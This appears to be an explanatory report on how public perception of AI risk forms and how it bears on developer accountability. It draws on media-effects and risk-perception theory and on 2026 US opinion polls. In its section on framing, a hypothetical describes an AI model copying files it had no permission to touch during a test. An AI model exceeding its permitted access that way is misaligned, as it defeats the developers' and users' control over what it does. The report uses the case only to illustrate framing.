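# How public understanding of AI risk forms and how it affects developer accountability

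## How people learn about a risk they cannot see, and what accountability requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas most older AI programs did one thing, such as play chess. AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

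Public argument about the dangers of these models concerns two kinds of danger, and most people are badly placed to judge either. The first is immediate harms, which AI already causes or is close to causing, such as fraud, job loss, bias or injury to users. The second is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Part of the reason is that developers do much of their testing inside the company, often before the public knows that a model exists, and largely decide what to publish. Outside evaluators (bodies that no developer owns, and that test models or review safety claims) often depend on the developer for access. The results that are published are technical. A figure for how often a model broke a rule in a simulated task means little to someone who does not know how the test works, and specialists disagree about what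 such a figure predicts. The nature of the harm also matters, because someone who uses a chatbot every day will find out that it gets facts wrong but will not learn how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Direct experience can reassure people about a hazard, as with driving, or alarm them, as with tornadoes. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) pointed out that people without direct experience of a hazard learn about it from other people and the media. For frontier AI, these sources are academics, journalists, company insiders, campaigners and politicians. Social scientists have studied for half a century how such messengers shape opinion, mostly on other subjects and mostly in the United States, and their theories give fairly definite expectations for AI.

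### What coverage does to the public agenda

*Agenda setting* is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The classic evidence comes from *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw's study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues. None of these voters had firmly decided how to vote. McCombs and Shaw also coded the political content of nine news outlets that served them. There was a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match, between the emphasis on the main issues in the outlets' major stories and the emphasis voters gave those issues. Even among voters who leaned towards one candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

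That correlation does not prove that coverage shapes voters' priorities, as McCombs and Shaw acknowledged. It compares a handful of issues across two lists and does not show whether any particular voter changed their mind after reading a particular story. Editors may have followed their readers, or both may have followed events such as the Vietnam War. Researchers have since taken the idea well beyond the United States, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount. Applied to AI, it implies that heavier coverage of AI risk should push AI up the list of issues that people name, but not that they will become more frightened. McCombs and Shaw borrowed this distinction from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about."

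*Concern* is how worried a person says they are when asked about a risk, while *salience* is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. The Chapel Hill interviewers asked voters what they were "most concerned about", but the question measured salience because it went on to ask for the two or three main things on which the government should concentrate, and voters had to come up with the issues themselves. A question that names AI and offers a scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried" measures concern. It doesn't limit how many issues a person can be very worried about, so the same person can be very worried about AI, pandemics, crime and the national debt without ever thinking about AI outside of surveys.

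Politicians have little reason to act when public concern is high but salience is low. High salience does not guarantee that people will act either. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review mainly of North American and European surveys, warns that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into action. It adds that survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

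### Frames and cues

Coverage also carries an interpretation. *Framing* means presenting an issue so that some aspects of it stand out over others. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Suppose that during a test, an AI model copies files it had no permission to touch. One reporter describes a security lapse that better engineering would fix. Another describes a reckless race between companies, which calls for regulation. A third treats the episode as an early sign that humans could lose control, and a fourth as a publicity stunt by a company that gains from making its product sound powerful. Each story gives readers something different to blame for the same event.

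Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the cautious program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. Omissions also affect opinion. Entman writes that before the Gulf War of 1991, US coverage presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people supported that option and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Similarly, if news about AI rarely mentions that a government could license models or make developers liable for damage, we should expect few people to demand either measure.

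Entman says explicitly that a frame in a news story does not necessarily affect readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. Counting frames in the press therefore does not measure public opinion. He also raises a problem with citing polls. If three fair wordings of one proposal get 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, there is no obvious way to tell which figure is the public's real view.

Many people judge an argument by who is making it. An *elite cue* is a signal from a politician or other leader that followers use to form their own opinion. The political scientist John Zaller set out the leading account in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his model, people who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster asks for their opinion,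 they form one from whatever comes to mind most readily. This suggests that party loyalty should be a weak predictor of people's views on AI while party leaders send mixed signals. Once the leaders take opposite sides, opinion should split along party lines, most widely among those who pay the most attention.

Twenty years later, Zaller revised much of this in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). The evidence that leaders move opinion had become stronger, he wrote, but the political scientist Gabriel Lenz had found that partisans give these borrowed opinions little weight when they choose a candidate: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Zaller also thought his book had neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Some belong to small groups with intense views on one subject. Others hardly register in polls until something triggers them. In 1963, President Kennedy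 believed that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief even though polls showed no such depth of feeling. So a partisan split over AI in the polls could matter very little in an election, and politicians might have good reason to fear a public that currently seems indifferent.

### Why some risks alarm people and others do not

Technical experts usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Ordinary people also consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could become a catastrophe. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the standard short statement of this research, groups such qualities under two headings, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliarity is high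 for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. People rated nuclear power high on both.

Existential risk from AI seems to rate high on both as well, so people should find it frightening once someone describes it. Reactions to AI as a whole are harder to predict, because hundreds of millions of people use it for email and homework, and familiarity ought to make a technology less alarming. The same person might therefore fear superhuman AI in the abstract and feel relaxed about the chatbot on their phone, even if the two come from the same company.

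Slovic's work also explains why a small accident can matter more than a large one. People treat an accident as a signal of what may follow. A train wreck that kills many people disturbs few beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar, while a minor mishap at a nuclear reactor suggests that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, built on this idea to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor set off large reactions. Information about a hazard passes through what they call amplification stations, such as the scientist who assesses the risk, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals and drops others. The reaction can then affect sales, insurance costs, regulation and other companies in the industry.

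Their leading case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that ran the plant, brought stricter rules and reduced the use of reactors worldwide. Such events can also harm firms that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of Vacherin from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. An AI developer with a clean record could similarly suffer from a competitor's accident.

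Kasperson and colleagues also listed events that carry a strong signal, and two of them fit AI closely. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public concludes that the managers are hiding the risks, and when scientists argue over a study, it concludes that the experts do not understand the hazard. Kasperson and colleagues expected such disputes to raise concern where people already fear the risk. They said less about people who do not fear it yet, and an argument among experts could just as well leave those people unconcerned.

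Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, so amplification in their sense does not mean exaggeration. They gave equal weight to attenuation, in which people pay too little attention to a serious danger, and their examples included smoking and indoor radon. Because the theory covers both responses, it explains somewhat less. Public panic about AI would count as amplification, and public indifference as attenuation. They called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which of the two will happen.

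In an early application to AI, Yao and Xi's *Where Risk Travels* (2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce. Users who noticed more hallucinations also perceived more media hype. Those who perceived more hype saw the risk as higher and were more willing to share information about it, but they were no more inclined to check what the AI told them. A survey at one point in time cannot show what caused what, and users in China may differ from users elsewhere.

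Public alarm also tends to pass. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts or interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Once people realize what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Institutions that the government set up during the excitement usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of the theory on US government organizations, found that organizational activity peaked with public concern or just after it, which suggests a fairly short window for reform. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, writes that attention seldom stays on one issue long enough to generate the pressure that effective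 change requires.

Critics have objected that Downs proposed too many stages and neglected the ways attention can last. AI might support the second objection. If the cycle holds, public attention should spike after a warning about AI and then slowly fade. But developers keep releasing new models and people keep using them at work, which may renew the public's interest before it fades.

### What counts as holding a company to account

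Public fear of a risk does not by itself hold anyone to account. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens noted in *Two Concepts of Accountability* that people often use the word as praise for an organization that behaves openly and responsibly. He also described a narrower sense, an arrangement between two parties, which is more useful for finding out whether accountability exists. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely supplying information.

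Bovens regarded transparency as an important precondition of accountability, but not as accountability itself. A developer that publishes a long safety report on a new model is transparent but not accountable if no one in particular can demand answers about the report and nothing happens to the company when the answers are poor. His definition does allow the obligation to answer to be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, and the consequences can come from someone other than the forum. Many audit offices and ombudsmen, for example, can only investigate and expose, and a parliament then applies the pressure. An outside evaluator with no power over a developer could play a similar part, provided that someone with power reads its findings.

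Bovens wrote about public bodies, which owe citizens an explanation because citizens delegated power to them. A private company's obligations come from law, contracts and its need for money and customers, so an AI developer answers to rather different forums.

- **Voters** cannot question a company or remove its managers. They can question and remove politicians, who can pass laws, which regulators can then enforce against the company. Their influence is real only if every one of these intermediaries does its part.
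- **Courts** can compel testimony and order payment. Bovens called legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because judges apply detailed standards. But somebody normally has to show a harm, which suits a lawsuit over an injured user far better than one over a possible catastrophe.
- **Regulators** can inspect and penalize, within whatever powers a legislature has given them.
- **Investors** can question managers, withhold money and sometimes replace the board. What they ask about may be growth rather than safety.
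- **Customers** can leave. A customer who cancels a subscription imposes a small consequence, usually without having asked for an explanation or received one. Bovens doubted whether loose groups of stakeholders amount to a full forum at all, since they often lack the means to judge and to punish.

A developer that answers to all of these forums faces what Bovens called the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria, so a decision that pleases investors may be unacceptable to a regulator. The forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision inside a large organization that outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible. With AI, some of those people may work for other companies, such as one that builds a product on the developer's model.

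Accountability also has a timing problem. It takes place mainly after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses, and after an extinction there would be no forum left. For existential risk, a forum can judge only what comes earlier: the tests a developer ran, the precautions it took and the promises it kept or broke. Bovens did allow for prevention, since actors who expect a bad verdict often change their conduct to avoid it.

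### From an event to a company's conduct

Together, the theories and the definition describe a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Something happens, or someone makes a finding. A messenger tells the public, and the media cover it. People change their beliefs and give the issue higher priority. They then put pressure on a forum, or act as one, and the developer changes what it does.

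| Link | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Event or finding to messenger | An insider or outsider learns of it and speaks in public |
| Messenger to coverage | News outlets report it, with a volume and a frame that one can measure |
| Coverage to belief | People who saw the coverage differ afterwards from similar people who did not |
| Belief to salience | More people name AI, without a prompt, among their most important issues |
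| Salience to pressure | People vote, donate, sue, protest or cancel because of AI |
| Pressure to company conduct | A developer does something costly that it would not otherwise have done |

Survey experiments are the cleanest way to study how media coverage affects people's beliefs. Researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their later answers, which can be done in a week. It is much harder to study how public pressure affects developers' conduct, because there are few developers and researchers cannot randomly choose which ones face public outrage.

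A strong result near the top of the table does not show that the later links hold. Lenz found that leaders moved their followers' opinions, but those opinions then did little to move votes. If each of the six links holds four times out of five, given that the one before it held, the whole chain holds only about once in four times (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). Similarly, if coverage correlates with belief at 0.7, and belief with political action at 0.7, the correlation between coverage and political action can still be zero.

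Accountability can also be at work where the chain does not appear. A judge can rule against a developer in a case that most people have never heard of. A developer may delay a model because its lawyers foresee a lawsuit that nobody has filed, although no outsider saw any pressure on it. The evidence for that would be in the company's own files, which the public also could not see when it was trying to judge the risk.

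## What opinion polls show

Polls can measure what people believe about AI and how much priority they give it, but most have measured only belief. The most detailed polls are American, so the figures below describe US adults unless otherwise noted.

### Concern in the autumn of 2026

Four national polls appeared between mid-September and early October 2026, soon after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development of advanced AI. The largest figure for existential risk comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. Interviewers asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which gives the 73 percent in the headline. Fourteen percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

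Politico commissioned a poll on how large people think the risk is. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 percent thought the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Politico described the combined 63 percent as seeing "a real possibility". However, people who chose "moderate" may have had a fairly remote chance in mind, and without them the figure is 37 percent.

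CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The fourth poll came from AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It asked about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 2,140 adults answered online or by phone on September 24–28. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent too slow.

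Many people who fear that AI threatens human survival are thinking of what other people might do with it. When respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step.

People also worry about immediate harms. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Across the two rounds, it asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61 percent on children's safety online, and 58 percent on jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect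 than a negative one, by 57 percent to 16.

Support for rules is even broader than concern. Ninety-one percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9 percent opposed it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These questions did not specify who would write the standards or what a company would have to prove, so people who support independent safety standards could still disagree about an actual bill.

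### How the question changes the answer

Polling on AI has close counterparts to Entman's puzzle about fair wordings that get different results. The clearest example concerns data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,397 adults, conducted March 19–23, 2026, in which 65 percent opposed building an AI data center in their community and 24 percent supported it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked almost the same question in almost the same weeks and found only 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor. Annenberg let respondents answer "neither", and 30 percent did.

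The two surveys differ in the same way on regulation. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13 percent said it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey offered three answers, and 65 percent chose "too little", 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". A majority wants more regulation in both surveys, but the share who seem content is twice as large in the Annenberg survey.

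Answer options matter most for the proposal to halt AI development, where the figures run from less than a third of the public to nearly two-thirds:

- The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on pace in September 2026. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.
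- Politico's poll set a pause against continued development and attached a reason to each. Forty-eight percent thought AI was "good enough" and favored a pause to reduce the risks. Thirty-one percent favored carrying on because of the benefits.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe.

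The Quinnipiac poll offers an option for people who would like AI to slow down somewhat, while the closest option in the other two polls is a pause. The polls also differ in date, sample and sponsor, so the options may not account for the whole spread. Still, a campaigner who cited two-thirds support for a halt and a lobbyist who cited 30 percent would both be telling the truth.

Support for caution also depends on how a poll presents competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favored a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a similar result from Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 81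 percent put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14 percent did the reverse. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico as saying that respondents to its poll were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". Support for caution was much lower when Politico presented falling behind as a possible result of caution than when Fox mentioned China as a reason to hurry.

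Americans do not seem preoccupied with leading the world in AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all. Most people seem to want AI to slow down, but many of them do not seem to have decided what they would give up for that.

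Polls also create some of the worry they record, because people think of a danger when a pollster names it. In March 2026, the online polling company YouGov asked people how concerned they were about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned. In an earlier YouGov survey that listed nine possible causes of extinction one by one, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons, which are also a technology, were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44 percent thought the same of AI. The surveys are years apart, and concern is not the same as likelihood, but it looks as though few people asked about "a technology" thought through the specific technologies that could cause extinction.

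Polls that offer a long list of answers have a weakness, because people can tick everything. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick no more than three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34 percent and a pandemic by 26 percent. People also readily agree with both favorable and unfavorable statements about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

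Some of the concern about human survival may be general unease about AI. Quinnipiac found that 38 percent of respondents were "very concerned" both when it asked about survival in September and when it asked "How concerned are you about AI" in March.

### The trend since 2023

Because wording matters so much, only a repeated question can show whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, points out that repeated questions about AI are rare. One of the few is about existential risk. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were concerned (19 percent very and 27 percent somewhat), and 13 percent were unsure.

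The 27-point gap between that 46 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not reliably measure a rise in concern, because the polls used different wording. Quinnipiac's "potentially threaten human survival" is a weaker statement than YouGov's "cause the end of the human race", so more people can accept it. The polls also differ in how they treat undecided people. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents failed to pick a level of concern, and leaving out YouGov's unsure group raises its figure from 46 to 53 percent (46 divided by 87) with no change in anyone's opinion.

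YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose between March and June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, shows that the longer rise since 2023 was among liberals, whose concern went from 42 percent to 61 percent. Concern among conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent over the same period.

Answers to broader questions shifted at a different time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" was 38 percent in December 2022, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had reached 52 percent by the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026, when it was again 52 percent. The share answering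 "more excited" fell from 15 percent to 9 percent.

Opinions about particular harms kept shifting during this plateau. In April 2025, 44 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That figure was 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September. The share who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Gallup (2026), surveying with Bentley University, found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

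These results are compatible because Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, so a person who already chose "more concerned" in 2023 cannot register further worry. The evidence fits a sudden rise in unease in early 2023, when many people first encountered chatbots, and slower growth since 2025 in the belief that AI will cause specific harms.

Worry seems to have grown in Britain as well. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI. But polls from two English-speaking allies that share much of their news are weak evidence about other countries. People could answer the same questions quite differently in a country where they expect AI to raise their living standards, or where criticizing it is risky.

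### The party gap

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. Other polls from 2026 also show more worry on the left. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a September 18–21 poll, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. The size of the gap varies a good deal with the question asked.

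| Answer | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March | 89% | 78% |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March | 49% | 28% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July | 80% | 58% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico's poll, in The Express Tribune; voters for Harris and Trump in 2024) | September | 70% | 60% |
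| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in Labow) | September | 76% | 54% |

In every row, more than half of Republicans share the Democrats' view, except where the answer is "very concerned". Most Republicans are worried too, but less intensely than Democrats. Labow reports that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

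Elite cues are an obvious possible explanation for partisan differences in opinion on AI. In Zaller's model, opinion splits once party leaders take opposite sides, and President Trump has played down the danger while the heads of AI companies warned of it. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In late 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican there, those shares were 44 and 56 percent. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46 percent. This pattern suggests that some people trust a technology more when their own side is in charge of it. News of an accident or a powerful new model would normally move both parties in the same direction, so it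 is hard to see what besides partisanship could have caused the reversal.

Cues explain less about fear of extinction. If conservatives had adopted the president's view, their concern should have dropped well below its 2023 level, but it fell by only one point. Perhaps the warnings of 2026 raised it and his reassurance lowered it by about the same amount. The trend line would look the same if conservatives had not paid attention. The rise among liberals also has several possible causes, including distrust of the president, distrust of technology companies and a change in who calls themselves liberal.

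The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey is a better test because the same 1,241 people answered both rounds. Between the winter and the summer of 2026, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 to 58 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 77 to 80. The change among all adults was small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new local data centers rose by 12 points overall, well beyond chance, and by 15 points among Republicans, from 39 to 54 percent. Republicans were therefore moving away from a president who treats AI development as a national priority, and their views shifted more on data centers that might be built near them than on regulation.

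Earlier studies found hardly any partisanship. Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning, reported that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The data, described in a technical report by Travis M., date from October 2025 and cover 16 separate worries. All the personal characteristics in the statistical model together accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in concern. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, conducted in October 2025 and published in July 2026, also concluded that AI was not a polarized issue.

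By October 2025 President Trump had been in office for nine months, so his party's control of the White House cannot have been enough to split the public over AI risk in general. The split may have required leaders to argue about that risk in public, as Zaller's model would predict. It may also have already existed unnoticed. An average of 16 worries can easily hide a partisan gap on one of them, and Quinnipiac's March poll shows a wider gap in the share of people who are "very concerned" than in the share who are concerned at all.

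If the model is right, the partisan gap should be widest among people who follow AI news most closely. Testing this would be more decisive than any of the evidence above, but it requires results broken down by party and attention together, and pollsters usually publish the two breakdowns separately. So far, elite cues explain the reversal in confidence well but the Republican turn against data centers rather poorly. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

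### Concern without priority

To measure the salience of AI, a survey has to ask people how important it is compared with other issues, and none of the figures so far measures this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the magazine The Argument, reports a poll that did, conducted among 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and six percent listed AI as one of their top two issues.

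In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about AI and human survival. In The Argument's poll, 6% put AI among their top two issues. Some of that 6% may not share the concern about survival, because they may be worried only about their jobs or may be enthusiasts who want the government to help AI along. The share of concerned people who make AI a priority may therefore be lower than the one in twelve you get by dividing 6% by 73%.

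Two separate totals give only a range for the overlap. It cannot be larger than the smaller total or smaller than the amount by which the two totals together exceed 1,000, so here it could be anything from 0 to 60. A survey that let people name their top five issues would find more people naming AI, but the overlap would still be uncertain. If 300 of the 1,000 named it (an invented figure), the overlap with the 730 could be anywhere from 30 to 300. Quinnipiac also interviewed adults in general, while The Argument polled registered voters, and the September warnings came between the two polls.

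A survey that puts both questions to the same people avoids all this. The Argument reported that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI as a top issue, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. For 1,000 voters it looks like this:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 20 | 250 | 270 |
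| Do not say it is likely | 40 | 690 | 730 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Among voters who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, about 7 percent made AI a top issue, barely more than the roughly 5 percent of other voters who did. The published percentages are rounded, so a difference that small may not be real.

That result is strange if one takes the answers literally. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compared it to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected it nationwide. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Zaller came to a similar view of opinions that hardly register until something triggers them. Alternatively, a voter may think extinction likely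 but doubt that any politician can prevent it, and sensibly vote on the price of food. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

### Knowledge, causes and action

Polls are poor at separating informed worry from vague worry. In the summer of 2026, 24 percent of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard little or nothing about AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. These people were rating their own knowledge, and Rutgers University found that such ratings do not match what people actually know, so the very concerned half may be the most confident people rather than the best informed.

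Opinions on AI are also only moderately stable. Annenberg's researchers compared each person's answers in the two rounds, about four months apart. For AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64, which means the earlier answer accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the later one. Some people had no doubt changed their minds for good reasons, and others probably made up an answer each time. Answers about how often people used AI, a question about their own behavior, had a similar correlation of 0.66.

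A poll taken at one moment cannot show what caused an opinion, such as whether using AI changes how people see it. In its early survey of extinction risks, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29 percent of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54 percent of non-users. Part of the reversal must come from the questions, since people can fear a distant catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful for the next ten years. The users have also changed, from a minority of early adopters to most of the population. In both polls, use could affect opinion or opinion could affect use, since experience with AI may calm people, or people alarmed by AI may avoid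 it.

Approval of a rule in a poll is weak evidence that anyone would vote, pay or protest for it, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. People's behavior towards AI often doesn't match their stated opinions. In March, 76 percent of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, yet 51 percent had used it to research topics that interested them. In a Rutgers University survey, 48 percent of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it. People also tend to see the danger as affecting others rather than themselves. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those in work were concerned about their own.

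Local data centers are the exception, because residents have a specific project to oppose and a council or utility to complain to. Their motives are practical. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents of a data center in their community three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

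## Academics and outside experts: what they believe and who trusts them

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is, mainly because they expect more benefits from it. Yet about the same share of experts as of ordinary Americans fear that regulation will be too weak. The significance of both findings depends on who counts as an expert, and researchers have defined the term in quite different ways.

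### Seventy-one futures

The most detailed comparison of academic and public views of AI is *Charting the AI perception gap*, published in *AI & Society* in April 2026. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany had released an earlier version with full tables of results, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". Then 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI each rated 15 statements picked at random.

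For each statement, people used six-point scales to rate how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall. A fifth question, on risk to society, got nearly the same answers as the one on personal risk, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average over all 71 statements | Experts | Public |
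|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | +25 | +13 |
| Risky | +19 | +35 |
| Useful | +15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

These gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the disagreement within each group, where the standard deviation was around 60 points. The two groups also ranked the statements in much the same order. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between the groups was 0.86 for overall ratings and 0.73 for likelihood ratings.

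Both experts and the public gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. When experts saw 10 points more benefit in AI, their overall rating was about 6 points higher, and when they saw 10 points more risk, it was about 2 points lower. For the public, it was 7 points higher and almost 4 points lower, respectively. Experts therefore gave risk about a third of the weight they gave benefit, while the public gave it about half.

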